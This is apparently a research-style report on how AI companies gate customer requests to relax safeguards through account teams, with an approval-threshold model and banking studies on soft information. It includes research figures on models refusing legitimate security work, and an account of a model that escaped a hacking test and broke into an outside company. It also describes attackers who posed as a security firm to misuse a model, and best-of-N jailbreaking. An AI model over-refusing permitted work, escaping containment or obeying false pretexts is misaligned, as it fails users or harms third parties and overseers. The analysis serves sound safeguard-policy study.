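# Sales relationships as gatekeepers for loosening AI safety restrictions

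## What is being loosened, and what a gatekeeper decides

Companies that sell access to AI models ship them with default safeguards: refusals, content filters, misuse classifiers (separate models that scan traffic for signs of abuse) and monitoring. These defaults obstruct some customers' lawful work, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft will relax certain safeguards for a named customer. This report calls such a change a safeguard adjustment. At several companies, customers request one through their account team (the staff assigned to sell, renew and support their contract), or can request one only if they have such a team.

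BreachLock is a typical applicant. It sells penetration tests, in which it breaks into clients' systems with their permission and reports the weaknesses it finds. In July 2026, it wrote that Anthropic had built a classifier for its model, Claude, that blocks offensive security work for everyone by default, because a prompt alone does not show whether a tester or an intruder wrote it (BreachLock, 2026). BreachLock therefore joined the Cyber Verification Program, through which Anthropic vets security professionals and then relaxes the block for them.

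The approval is narrow. Anthropic divides the activity it blocks into prohibited use, such as writing ransomware, which almost never has a defensive purpose, and high-risk dual use, such as exploiting a vulnerability, which often does. It adjusts restrictions only for dual use. According to an approval notice that one customer posted online, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), the change covers a single account and the uses described in the application, and Anthropic may narrow or revoke it.

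### Four things a vendor can relax

Content filters are the simplest case. In Foundry, its cloud service for AI models, Microsoft runs classifiers on the user's prompt and the model's output to detect risks such as hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence. Any customer can change the severity level at which a filter acts, but turning a filter off requires Microsoft's approval. A firm that moderates violent posts for a social network would have reason to ask for that approval. Anthropic's cyber classifier also sits between the customer and the model, and relaxing it doesn't change the model itself.

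OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes training models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and also running classifier-based monitors. A vendor can turn off a filter for one account with a setting, but a trained refusal is part of the model and harder to remove customer by customer. One solution is to train a second version of the model, as OpenAI did with GPT‑5.5‑Cyber. OpenAI trained it mainly to be more permissive on security tasks and did not expect it to be much more capable than ordinary GPT‑5.5.

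The third kind of adjustment is access to a less restricted model. Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can buy it. Claude Mythos 5.2 lacks those additional safeguards, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists it as available only to approved partners. A gatekeeper who decides which of the two a customer may buy is therefore also deciding which safeguards apply to that customer.

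Relaxing monitoring or data retention limits the vendor's view of what the customer does, but it does not make the model answer anything it would otherwise refuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through. Each request may look unremarkable, and the pattern appears only when the requests are examined together. Anthropic therefore keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days by default. Under zero data retention, the vendor stores neither. Microsoft's modified abuse monitoring is an intermediate option. For customers it approves, Microsoft stops storing prompts for human review, though automated review may continue.

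Customers often want less data retention for reasons unrelated to misuse. Banks and law firms, for instance, hold information they must keep confidential. But if a customer was approved by mistake, misuse is hardest to detect when that customer has both looser refusals and no stored logs. Anthropic's cyber program requires retention by default, except for organisations that already have an exemption. OpenAI treats reduced refusals and zero data retention as separate requests.

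### Why the customer counts as well as the prompt

OpenAI's example of an ambiguous request is "find vulnerabilities in my code". The sender may want to patch the code, or may have stolen it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives an example from biology, a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The question is routine for a vaccine researcher, but answering it is also a step towards altering a virus to escape immunity. A safeguard based only on the request's text will turn away some researchers and help some attackers, wherever the vendor sets the threshold.

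Letting users explain their purpose in the prompt does not solve this, since anyone can type a false explanation. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes attackers who told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm doing defensive testing. They used it to target roughly thirty organisations and got into a few.

Honest users have had the opposite problem, with models refusing legitimate requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,390 prompts from a student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, but they refused more often on some of the most useful work, including 43.8% of prompts about hardening systems and 34.3% of those about analysing malware.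 They refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the user's authorisation and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers reworded the refused prompts to remove the claim of authorisation, refusals on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. The models date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but a model still cannot check a claim that exists only in the conversation.

One response is to read prompts more carefully. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes assessing each request along several dimensions of offensive and defensive value instead of banning whole topics. This could well shrink the grey area, but identical prompts would still get the same scores regardless of who sent them.

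Wybitul's alternative is to use evidence from outside the conversation, such as identity checks, institutional affiliation or a professional certificate. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed such authorisation schemes as hypothetical, but by May 2026 they were in commercial use. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives examples in which vetting widens what a user can request, though the content of the prompt still matters. GPT‑5.5 refused to give a default user a working demonstration of a published vulnerability, but it gave one to a vetted user. It refused even the vetted user when asked to run the attack against a live target. Only GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, for which OpenAI requires stronger verification, carried out that request.

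### Who handles a request, and where sales comes in

On the vendor's side, the account executive is the salesperson responsible for the customer's contract. A safeguards or trust team (the name varies) handles misuse, and at Anthropic this team signed the approval notice. Lawyers write the conditions into the contract. For example, the terms for OpenAI's trusted-access program are part of the customer's services agreement.

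The customer's own administrator also acts as a gatekeeper. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an owner or administrator must submit an organisation's application. Anthropic vets the organisation and sets rules about whom it may add. On most business products, the owner or administrator must then switch on the access after approval and choose who gets it, which can be up to 75 people for the middle tier, meant for penetration testers.

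Sales staff can play four different roles in all this.

- **Condition of eligibility.** The customer must have a sales relationship before it can apply. Microsoft accepts requests to turn off filters or modify abuse monitoring only from customers whom an account team manages or who belong to an eligible program. These customers must then still win approval.
- **Point of intake.** The request enters through the salesperson. An organisation that wants Daybreak Red, the upper tier of OpenAI's cyber program, starts by contacting its account representative, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, and OpenAI then runs its own eligibility and suitability checks.
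- **Advocate.** The salesperson argues the customer's case inside the vendor. The public evidence for this role is thin. Anthropic tells users of its models on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud platform, to ask their account team about an exemption from the retention rule. Presumably someone on that team then takes the case to a colleague, but Anthropic does not describe what happens next.
- **Decision-maker.** The salesperson grants or refuses the adjustment. None of the procedures cited here gives sales staff that power. An informal nod or veto would not show up in a help page, though, so this is weak evidence about practice.

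The roles cause different kinds of harm when they fail. An eligibility condition can exclude a good applicant before anyone reviews the case. An advocate leaves the decision to the reviewer but can change what the reviewer hears.

### Two errors and a rule for weighing them

A gatekeeper makes a false approval by granting an adjustment to a customer who misuses it or lets others misuse it, and a false denial by refusing one to a customer with a legitimate need.

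In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was responding to a break-in by an autonomous AI system. The responders wanted to run the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events through commercial models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team switched to GLM‑5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), on its own machines. Fortune (2026) later identified the models that had refused much of the work as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Nobody had turned down an application for looser restrictions, so this was not strictly a false denial, but a defender with a rejected application would have been in the same position.

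A request can also be denied without anyone making a decision. In *Zero Data Retention (ZDR) request*, a mid-2026 post on OpenAI's community forum, a customer describes spending two weeks trying the sales form, the support desk and direct messages to six account executives, with no substantive reply from sales. It is unclear whether the customer qualified, and apparently no one at OpenAI found out.

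A gatekeeper who wants to avoid both errors has to trade one against the other. Let p be the chance that the adjustment leads to misuse, B the benefit if the customer uses it legitimately, and H the harm if it does not. Refusing yields zero. Approving yields B with probability 1 − p and costs H with probability p, so approval is worthwhile when

(1 − p)B > pH.

Rearranging gives B > p(B + H), so the gatekeeper should approve whenever p is below the cut-off

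p* = B / (B + H).

If, to use invented figures, legitimate use is worth $100,000 and misuse would do $50 million of damage, p* is 100,000 / 50,100,000, or about 0.2%. A customer with a 0.1% chance of misuse passes, because the expected benefit of $99,900 exceeds the expected harm of $50,000. A customer with a 1% chance fails, because the expected harm of $500,000 far exceeds the expected benefit of $99,000. Both customers have at least a 99% chance of legitimate use, and they would probably be hard to tell apart in a meeting.

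Under this rule, even good decisions will produce both false approvals and false refusals. If 1,000 applicants each have a 0.1% chance of being dishonest, the gatekeeper should approve them all and expect one false approval. If the chance is 1%, the gatekeeper should refuse them all, including about 990 honest ones. One scandal or one aggrieved customer is therefore poor evidence about how well a gate works.

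Nobody knows these quantities precisely. When H is much larger than B, the cut-off is close to B/H, so a tenfold error in H produces roughly a tenfold error in the cut-off. The cut-off is about 2% if the harm is $5 million and 0.02% if it is $500 million. Estimating p is no easier, partly because it depends on more than the customer's intentions. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports attempted misuse that involved stolen enterprise credentials, so an honest firm with careless security can be riskier than its reputation suggests.

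The most serious omission is the question of who could be harmed. SANS, a security training organisation, recounts that the incident at Hugging Face began inside OpenAI, which was testing a model's hacking ability with some of the usual safety limits turned down. The model escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. OpenAI was running its own evaluation, but a customer with loosened restrictions can harm outsiders in the same way.

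Suppose the vendor would end up paying only $1 million of the $50 million, through lawsuits and lost business. If it counts only its own losses, its cut-off rises from 0.2% to about 9%, and it will approve many customers it should refuse given the victims' losses. A salesperson's personal cut-off may be different again, depending on how the vendor pays. A vendor that counts only its own revenue will also undercount the benefits of approval. Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use* points out that refusing legitimate security work both reduces the value a provider creates and weakens defence. The vendor will miss much of the harm to defence, which pushes it towards refusing too often.

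B and H should also include only what the approval changes. Hugging Face found another model when the first ones refused, and an attacker might do the same. The availability of other models reduces both B and H by amounts that are hard to guess.

The rule treats the decision as yes or no, but a gatekeeper can also grant a lower tier, limit the number of users or require logging. These conditions change p and H. A vendor that can see misuse early and withdraw access may prevent most of the harm, and so be able to approve customers it would otherwise have to turn away.

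## How AI companies route requests for looser safeguards

Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all at some point referred customers who wanted looser safeguards to their sales staff, though at different stages and for different requests. All four revise their instructions, and Anthropic and OpenAI have done so several times in 2026 alone, so the date of each document matters.

### Microsoft

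Microsoft has asked for an account relationship since at least 2023. Under the June 2026 version of its rule, only customers who have an account team or are in "an eligible program" can still ask to turn guardrails (its newer name for content filters) partly or fully off. Microsoft does not name the programs. Customers use separate forms for guardrails and abuse monitoring, and Microsoft warns that the criteria for turning off monitoring may be stricter for some advanced models.

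According to Microsoft's FAQ on restricted services, as of July 2025, applicants choose an intended use from a fixed list and apply from an organisation's email address, since Microsoft rejects personal ones. Microsoft then checks whether the applicant is a managed customer, meaning one that works directly with a Microsoft account team, and aims to reply within five to ten business days. An approval covers only the use named on the form. Customers without an account team can still submit the form, and Microsoft offers to contact them about any eligibility program they could join.

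Neither document identifies who decides, but posts on Microsoft's help forum offer some evidence. *Regarding the review status of the Azure OpenAI opt-out application* (坂井, 2025) reproduces an email from a "Cognitive Services Gating Team" confirming a request to modify abuse monitoring. In an April 2026 reply to *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters* (Mujtaba, 2026), a moderator working for Microsoft wrote that the gating team approves modified guardrails for enterprise customers based on their use case. These posts suggest that a separate team decides requests, while sales contributes the account relationship that makes a customer eligible.

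A customer's account status can decide whether its request is approved. *Azure OpenAI API* (Bell, 2026) describes a startup that handles sensitive data and had already set its filters to block only content rated high-risk. A filter still blocked a prompt that Bell considered harmless, even after the company redacted it. The startup applied for modified guardrails, and on 3 May 2026 Bell reported that Microsoft had refused, giving only "Unmanaged" as the reason. Microsoft added that it was not accepting applications for managed status, so the startup had no obvious next step.

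The stated reason is about Bell's commercial standing, and nothing in it suggests that anyone assessed what the startup wanted to do. The post doesn't show whether a reviewer who looked at the use case would have approved it. Microsoft's message also labels the reason field "Optional", so other applicants may get no reason.

Microsoft gave the same reason three years earlier. Rahimi (2023), in *Data Science*, wrote that Microsoft had turned down a financial technology company in July 2023 as an "UNMANAGED CUSTOMER", and that neither a support ticket nor conversations with sales experts had clarified how to become a managed one. A Microsoft support worker replied that managed customers are on a Managed Account List and should each have an account team and an owner in MSX, Microsoft's internal sales system. The worker believed the restriction existed because modified filters carry a greater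 risk of misuse. This guess seems to be the closest thing to a public rationale. It explains why Microsoft would want to approve these requests individually, but not why it would require customers to have an account team.

Even a named contact at the company may not be enough to qualify. Hussein (2025) reports in *Managed customers* that he received the answer "Unmanaged" despite belonging to Microsoft's program for startups and having a customer manager there. Hussein had applied to have the filter removed only in the hope of speeding up the model, which was taking 50 seconds on average to start answering. Microsoft's current rule admits customers in eligible programs, so a startup in the same position might qualify today, but only if Microsoft counts the startup program as eligible.

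Customers who ask how to become managed have received contradictory advice. The moderator who answered 坂井 in June 2025 said to contact the sales team. A month later, Microsoft said in its FAQ that it could not accept requests to become a managed customer. Microsoft does not explain in these documents how it chooses managed customers. Vendors usually assign account staff to customers who spend a lot or might, and Microsoft presumably does the same. If so, the eligibility condition works partly as a spending threshold, and a small company will fail it even if it is careful.

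Customers in these cases reported the same reason for refusal in 2023, 2025 and 2026, which is evidence that Microsoft enforces the condition. The cases don't show how often Microsoft approves requests, because people post on a help forum when something has gone wrong.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's process has changed more. When OpenAI launched its trusted-access pilot on 5 February 2026, security teams that needed its more permissive models could only express interest in an invite-only program. By June, OpenAI was taking online applications from individuals and organisations, but an organisation that also served its own customers through the same OpenAI account had to talk to its OpenAI contact before applying. On 10 August, OpenAI added two tiers to the program, which it now calls Daybreak, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Daybreak Blue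 is for defensive work such as analysing malware or checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red also covers authorised attacks, such as penetration tests.

In its onboarding guide, updated in early December 2026, OpenAI tells the owner of an organisation's account to apply for the Blue tier inside the product and to contact the account representative about the Red tier. In its late-November overview of the program, however, OpenAI gives the in-product application under a heading that covers both tiers. The onboarding guide is later and more specific, so it is probably more accurate.

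An applicant may also have to complete an intake form. On OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* form, applicants first state whether they are a government body or directly supporting one, and they must agree to answer further questions before and after they get access. If OpenAI wants a business check, the identity-verification company Persona emails the contact named on the form and carries out what OpenAI calls "Know Your Business" verification. OpenAI then runs its internal checks.

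OpenAI does not say what would make an applicant unsuitable, but it lists four factors it weighs: identity and trust verification, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. The last factor adds benefits to outsiders to B, the benefit side of the approval rule. It may also favour large security companies, because their contributions are easy to see and their account representatives can describe them. OpenAI does not give the weights, so it is unclear how much this factor matters.

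If OpenAI approves the request, it confirms which tier, users and models the approval covers. The approval takes effect only when the customer's administrator switches Daybreak on for particular users or projects. Red customers must also enforce single sign-on, so that staff log in through a system the organisation controls.

The tier a customer needs depends on the model:

| Model | What the customer needs for reduced refusals |
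| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Blue |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Red approval for the organisation, though a user there may then work with only Blue switched on |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Red, approved and switched on for the request |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | Red |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red, plus separate approval for this model |

A company that applies online for Blue and never speaks to a salesperson therefore gets reduced refusals only on OpenAI's older models. For the newest ones, customers following the onboarding guide start with their account representative, so the program depends more on sales than the online application suggests. This reliance on sales may lessen as models age. In a slightly earlier November version of its overview, OpenAI said it was working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue customers.

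Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI says some individuals may have Red access "as an exception", but it does not say who grants these exceptions or on what grounds.

OpenAI says, "A commercial agreement or purchase alone does not guarantee access." It wrote this about GPT-5.5-Cyber in June and about the whole program in November. The statement rules out automatic approval for paying customers but leaves open whether a large contract helps.

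The account team stays involved after approval. OpenAI tells customers who don't see the Daybreak control in their settings to ask their account team to confirm their eligibility. The account team also takes correction requests when OpenAI has attached an approval to the wrong workspace. OpenAI asks customers to include in these requests, among other details, whether the new set-up raises a billing or budget question, so at this stage the same team handles both the customer's access and its commercial terms.

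Other companies' sales staff can also be involved. Customers have been able to use Daybreak through Amazon Bedrock since August 2026. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) requires them to enrol in OpenAI's program, but the onboarding guide sends them to their AWS account team for access. Customers can also buy a service from a security company that has its own approval and uses the model on their behalf, without giving them access to it. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists Accenture, CrowdStrike and Cisco among these partners, and invites interested readers to contact their security provider or OpenAI's sales team.

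### Google

Google used to restrict a setting much like Microsoft's but has since made most of the restriction irrelevant. Developers set a blocking threshold for each of the Gemini models' filters, which cover hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. The BLOCK_NONE threshold removes blocking altogether. *Trying to understand purpose and safeguards around safety settings*, an undated thread on Google's developer forum, reproduces the error message that appeared when an unapproved customer of Vertex, Google's cloud AI platform, tried to use BLOCK_NONE. According to the message, the customer could gain access by getting onto an allowlist through its Google account team or by switching to monthly invoiced billing.

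One developer in the thread wanted game characters to flirt, but the sexual-content filter rated flirting as high-risk. Another, who ran a small games company, looked up the conditions for invoiced billing. A customer had to have been a registered business for at least a year, expect to spend at least $40,000 a year on Google Cloud, and be in a country where Google offered it. The company was too new and was not yet spending that much.

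None of these conditions concerns how the customer would use unfiltered output. Another participant suggested that invoiced billing gives Google a legal entity to hold responsible, which is plausible because an established business with an invoice address is easier to trace than someone with a credit card. The $40,000 minimum is harder to defend as a safety measure, because it excludes small honest firms and does little to stop a dishonest one with money.

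By July 2026, a customer who wanted unblocked text no longer needed either solution. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the configurable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and every later model. An example later in the document still gives medium blocking as the default, probably because it wasn't updated. BLOCK_NONE remains restricted, which is odd because the main difference Google describes is that BLOCK_NONE returns harm scores and "off" does not. Customers cannot configure the filters for child sexual abuse material or personal information. Google says the filters do not directly influence the model's behavior, so a model may still decline a request when every configurable filter is off.

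Microsoft and Google both sell general-purpose models with broadly similar content filters, but Google now gives every customer a choice that Microsoft reserves for a few. Requiring customers to go through an account team is therefore a policy choice, and Google has decided it doesn't need to. Google does not explain the change, and the same approach would not suit every safeguard, since an unfiltered insult does much less damage than a working attack on a power grid.

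### Anthropic

Anthropic has moved away from taking requests through sales, but the change is smaller than it appears. In April 2026, customers already applied to its Cyber Verification Program through a web form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*. The only customers it sent to a sales representative were organisations with zero data retention, which were not eligible for the program.

By July, customers who bought directly from Anthropic were applying through its Verification Portal. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* also told customers with a sales-managed Enterprise or Teams account to contact their sales representative "to get started". The instruction ends a paragraph about data retention, so Anthropic may have meant only that a salesperson would help turn retention on. The list of routes that follows sends all direct customers to the portal, with no exception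 for sales-managed accounts. Even so, many customers with those accounts would probably have followed the instruction and called their salesperson.

In July, customers who used Claude through Microsoft Foundry filled in a separate form, and those using a coding tool or another app built on Claude had to ask its maker. The program was not available on Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex.

In August, Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* described the portal as the way to get access to all its verification programs and to some models that are not generally available. By October, when Anthropic introduced three tiers of access, it had removed the instruction about sales representatives. Applicants on the large cloud platforms now used the portal too, after linking their cloud accounts. Anthropic gives no reason for the change. It may simply be that running three tiers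 on several clouds through individual salespeople would have been difficult.

In the current version, which dates from November 2026 or later, the applicant verifies as a business or an individual, describes the security work, chooses a tier, supplies the evidence that tier requires and accepts the terms. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access, the lowest tier, within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, but it warns that Red Team reviews are taking longer because of high demand. It sets no target for Specialized Access, which it reviews with the US government. Applicants who ask for a higher tier but qualify only for a lower one receive the lower tier while the review continues.

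In July, Anthropic said that it expected to decline some eligible applications by mistake, and it offered a form for appeals. It now advises rejected applicants to reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. In October, it listed reasons why an organisation might not get access. They include the nature of its work, trouble confirming its identity, and a customer base that is mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement, but not how much the organisation spends with Anthropic.

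Account teams still have several jobs, including paperwork for customers who have a committed contract with Anthropic and want to use Mythos, the less restricted model, through a cloud provider. After approval, the account team sends these customers a short form that links their cloud account to the contract so that their discount applies. Anthropic turns on Mythos only after the customer returns the form and accepts a private offer in the cloud provider's marketplace. Going by the instructions, the account team has no say in the approval, but it could delay access if it is slow.

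Account teams also answer questions about retention exemptions on Bedrock and help customers whose approval went to the wrong organisation. On its November page about its most capable models, Anthropic still tells customers to ask their account team about models with limited availability and about grants, its term for permissions it gives approved organisations. Customers can therefore still start with a salesperson, though they apply through the portal.

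Organisations already in the Cyber Verification Program or Project Glasswing, an earlier Anthropic access scheme, kept their access in October without reapplying through the new process. Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access, the most permissive tier.

### What the companies do not publish

None of these documents gives an approval rate. The closest is OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (3 September 2026), which reports 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces but not how many applied. An approval rate would not show whether the decisions were good, because that depends on who applied. It would be more useful to know whether applicants with an account representative do better than those with similar evidence but no representative.

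The companies also don't say who can reverse a reviewer's refusal or how often that happens, although Microsoft has a gating team and Anthropic's safeguards team signed the approval notice that one customer posted. None of them says whether a salesperson may contact the reviewer about a pending application. The salesperson might only pass on a missing certificate, which could be harmless, but might also remind the reviewer that a large renewal depends on the answer. The published procedures don't forbid such reminders, though there is no evidence that they occur.

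Delay probably gives account staff some influence even where they have no formal role. 坂井 waited more than ten business days, wrote to the gating team's address, got no reply, and then received the advice to contact sales. The customer who spent two weeks trying to arrange zero data retention at OpenAI eventually messaged six account executives. When an application through the official channel is slow or gets no reply, a customer with a contact inside the company can ask that person to find out what happened, while other customers can only wait or post on a forum.

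### The routes compared

The table gives each route as of the latest document cited above, with Google's old route included for comparison.

| Route | What the company relaxes | Who may apply | Through whom | What the company checks | Who is said to decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, June 2026 | Guardrails, partly or fully; abuse monitoring | Customers with an account team or in an eligible program | Online form | Managed status or program membership; use case | Gating team, according to forum posts |
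| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue, December 2026 | Refusals of security work on older models | Individuals, organisations, governments | Online application | Identity or business; risk; intended use; benefit to wider security | OpenAI, team not named |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red, December 2026 | Refusals on newer models; access to cyber models | Organisations | Account representative | As for Blue, with a separate eligibility decision | OpenAI, team not named |
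| Google, old route, undated | Blocking by the configurable filters | Customers with an account team or invoiced billing | Account team or billing application | For billing: age of business, expected spending, country | Not stated |
| Google, July 2026 | The same filters, off by default | No application needed | Nobody | Nothing | The customer |
| Anthropic, November 2026 or later | Blocks on dual-use security work | Individuals for the lowest tier; organisations for all three | Verification Portal | Identity or business; security work; security controls; more evidence for higher tiers | Anthropic, with the US government involved in reviews for the top tier |

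## What an account relationship reveals about risk

Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI explains why it ties some safeguard adjustments to an account team. The best defence of this practice is that account staff know things about a customer that help estimate p, the chance that an adjustment leads to misuse.

### The case for account teams

A vendor may know little about a self-service customer beyond an email address and a payment card. Didit's *KYC in the LLM Era*, a blog post by a company that sells identity checks, describes Anthropic's February 2026 report that three Chinese AI labs had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to run 16 million exchanges with Claude and train cheaper models on the results. Fraud on this scale would be much harder if each account required a sales meeting, because software can open accounts automatically but a person has to attend each meeting.

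By the time a company signs an enterprise contract, its account team will usually know the company's legal name, who pays the bill, which managers are responsible and what the project is meant to do. If a security firm says it needs looser restrictions to test a client's network, the account executive can also ask who the client is, who authorised the test and why the default model isn't enough. An impostor would have to invent answers that a genuine tester already has, keep them consistent over several calls and perhaps forge documents.

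A contract also gives the vendor a legal entity to sue and lets the vendor require logging, staff training or quick reporting of incidents. This should make an honest but careless customer supervise its staff better. It does less to deter a customer who intends misuse and expects to get away with it, and a firm with $1 million in assets can lose at most $1 million, even if its misuse does $50 million of damage.

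Recent proposals for tiered access use some of the same reasoning. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would base access to the most capable systems on legitimate need, organisational responsibility, technical safeguards and the consequences of misuse. It also calls for identity checks, logging and revocation, so that the vendor can trace every use to an accountable party. An account team could help assess need and responsibility, but it is less useful for the other requirements, which depend on what happens after the customer signs.

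### What account staff do not see

An account team deals mainly with the people who buy the product and does not know most of the people who use it. In April 2026, Anthropic had limited an early version of Mythos to about 40 companies. A security executive quoted in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimated that this probably meant thousands of individual users. Outsiders reached the model that month, reportedly through one of Anthropic's contractors rather than a customer. No salesperson can vouch for thousands of people, and a respectable company may employ someone who would misuse the model.

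Stolen credentials are just as hard for the account team to notice, because the thief appears in the vendor's records as the customer. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists credential compromise among seven security risks of giving outside evaluators access to models. Another is access that continues after it should have ended, as when a consultant leaves a project but keeps a working key. Both can happen even when the customer has been honest with the vendor.

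A customer might also resell its access to people the vendor has never vetted. The account team could see this as good news because usage would go up.

Finally, a customer can describe its project accurately when it signs and start a different one a year later. Microsoft's dispute with the Israeli Ministry of Defense shows how little a vendor may learn about such a change, even with a large customer. The dispute concerned the terms of use for Microsoft's cloud services and did not involve a request to adjust safeguards. According to a shareholder proposal published by the advocacy group IPJC (2026), Microsoft at first found no evidence of misuse but acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers. In August 2025, The Guardian reported that a military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings from mass surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls.

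A second investigation found evidence that supported parts of The Guardian's report, and Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Smith, told staff that The Guardian had relied partly on outside sources with information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. The investigators worked from Microsoft's financial records, documents and messages and never opened the customer's files. In its June 2026 *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft said it was improving its checks before signing national-security contracts and promised periodic reviews of how its policies apply when the scope of work changes.

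Some employees close to the customer may have had useful knowledge that didn't reach the first review. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, argues that the review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". Senior executives considered whether staff in Israel had concealed information, but that doesn't prove they had. In May 2026, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that the head of the local marketing and sales office had left after an internal investigation into its work with the ministry.

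### Hard and soft information

Economists who study banks distinguish between hard information, which other people can check, and soft information, which they can't. *Information Production and Capital Allocation* (Stein, 2002) gives the example of a loan officer who has worked with the president of a small company and come to believe that the president is honest, prudent and hardworking. The officer may be right but can't prove it in a report to head office. A mortgage applicant's tax returns, by contrast, mean the same thing to anyone who reads them.

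Liberti and Petersen (2018) treat hard and soft information as ends of a continuum in their research review, *Information: Hard and Soft*. They point out that scoring an impression does not make it hard information. If two account executives each rate a customer's honesty as 3 out of 5, a reviewer learns little unless both mean the same thing by 3.

A vendor can get most of the hard information about a customer without an account team. Company registers list legal names and addresses, billing records show who pays, and OpenAI already uses Persona to verify businesses. The account team adds mostly soft information, such as a sense that the customer's security manager is competent, or that the customer became vague when the conversation turned to its client. The case for involving account staff therefore depends on whether these impressions are accurate and whether they reach the person who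 decides.

In Stein's model, a chief executive divides limited capital between two divisions, whose managers can find out which of their projects are good. Both managers want more capital, so they will describe all their projects as good. When the information is soft, the chief executive can't check these reports and so can't rely on them. The managers know this and put less effort into learning about their projects. Soft information therefore favours letting the person who has it make the decision, as the head of a small local bank does. Hard information can have the opposite effect, because managers work harder when they can win capital with evidence that their superiors can check.

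An AI company with a separate reviewer resembles the larger organisation, so its account staff have more reason to collect certificates than to judge character. Letting account staff make the decision would still not give the company the small bank's advantage. The local banker has a fixed amount to lend, so a bad loan uses up money that could have gone to a better borrower, whereas a salesperson can get a doubtful customer approved without giving up a good one.

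The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Liberti and Petersen cite one study in which soft information helped predict loan defaults better than public information alone, but loan officers' discretionary decisions did not. They also describe how nineteenth-century credit agencies collected facts and rumours from local merchants, lawyers and bankers and reduced them to two published scores. The agencies' detailed private reports predicted business failures better than the scores. Microsoft's test reduces an account relationship even further, to managed or unmanaged, which probably discards most of what the account team has learned.

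### Do staff pass on bad news?

An account executive who has vouched for a customer has a reason to stay quiet about later doubts. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) studied a similar problem in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, using records on 100 loan officers and 1,248 firms at a multinational bank in Argentina. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and rated its risk every month, so a bad rating could reflect poorly on the officer's earlier recommendation.

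The bank recommended that officers hand over each firm after three years. The monthly chance of a handover was below 5% for the first two and a half years, but rose above 15% in the three months before the three-year mark. The timing depended on when the officer had taken on the firm, not on how the firm was doing. The researchers could therefore compare ratings given when a handover was unlikely with those given when one was close. They also controlled for other banks' ratings of the same firms.

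At the end of the second year, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1, the safest rating, but at the end of the third year they were 28 percentage points more likely. The ratings became more accurate even when the bank kept the same officer in charge, so the prospect of a successor was enough to improve them. A computer-generated rating based only on verifiable data showed no such pattern, so the officers had probably known more than they reported.

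Loan officers had good reason to keep quiet about bad news. An officer who downgraded a firm during the third year went on to manage 15% fewer firms. The damage to the officer's career was two to four times as large if a successor exposed the bad news. New officers who downgraded a firm in their first six months suffered no such damage. Pay can also distort reports. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2013) found that officers rewarded for volume rated the same loans as less risky.

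An AI company could use the same idea by having a new account executive review each customer before its adjustment comes up for renewal. The effect would probably be smaller than at the bank, because about 13% of the bank's borrowers defaulted within a year and defaults are easy to detect.

Misuse is much rarer, and a successor who sees no more than the predecessor did can't expose it. Rotation also has drawbacks. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) argues that when information is soft, an employer can't tell whether the old officer or the new one is to blame for a bad result, which gives both a reason to slack. The new account executive would also lack the predecessor's knowledge of the customer, which was the reason for consulting the account team.

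### What a fairly good check achieves

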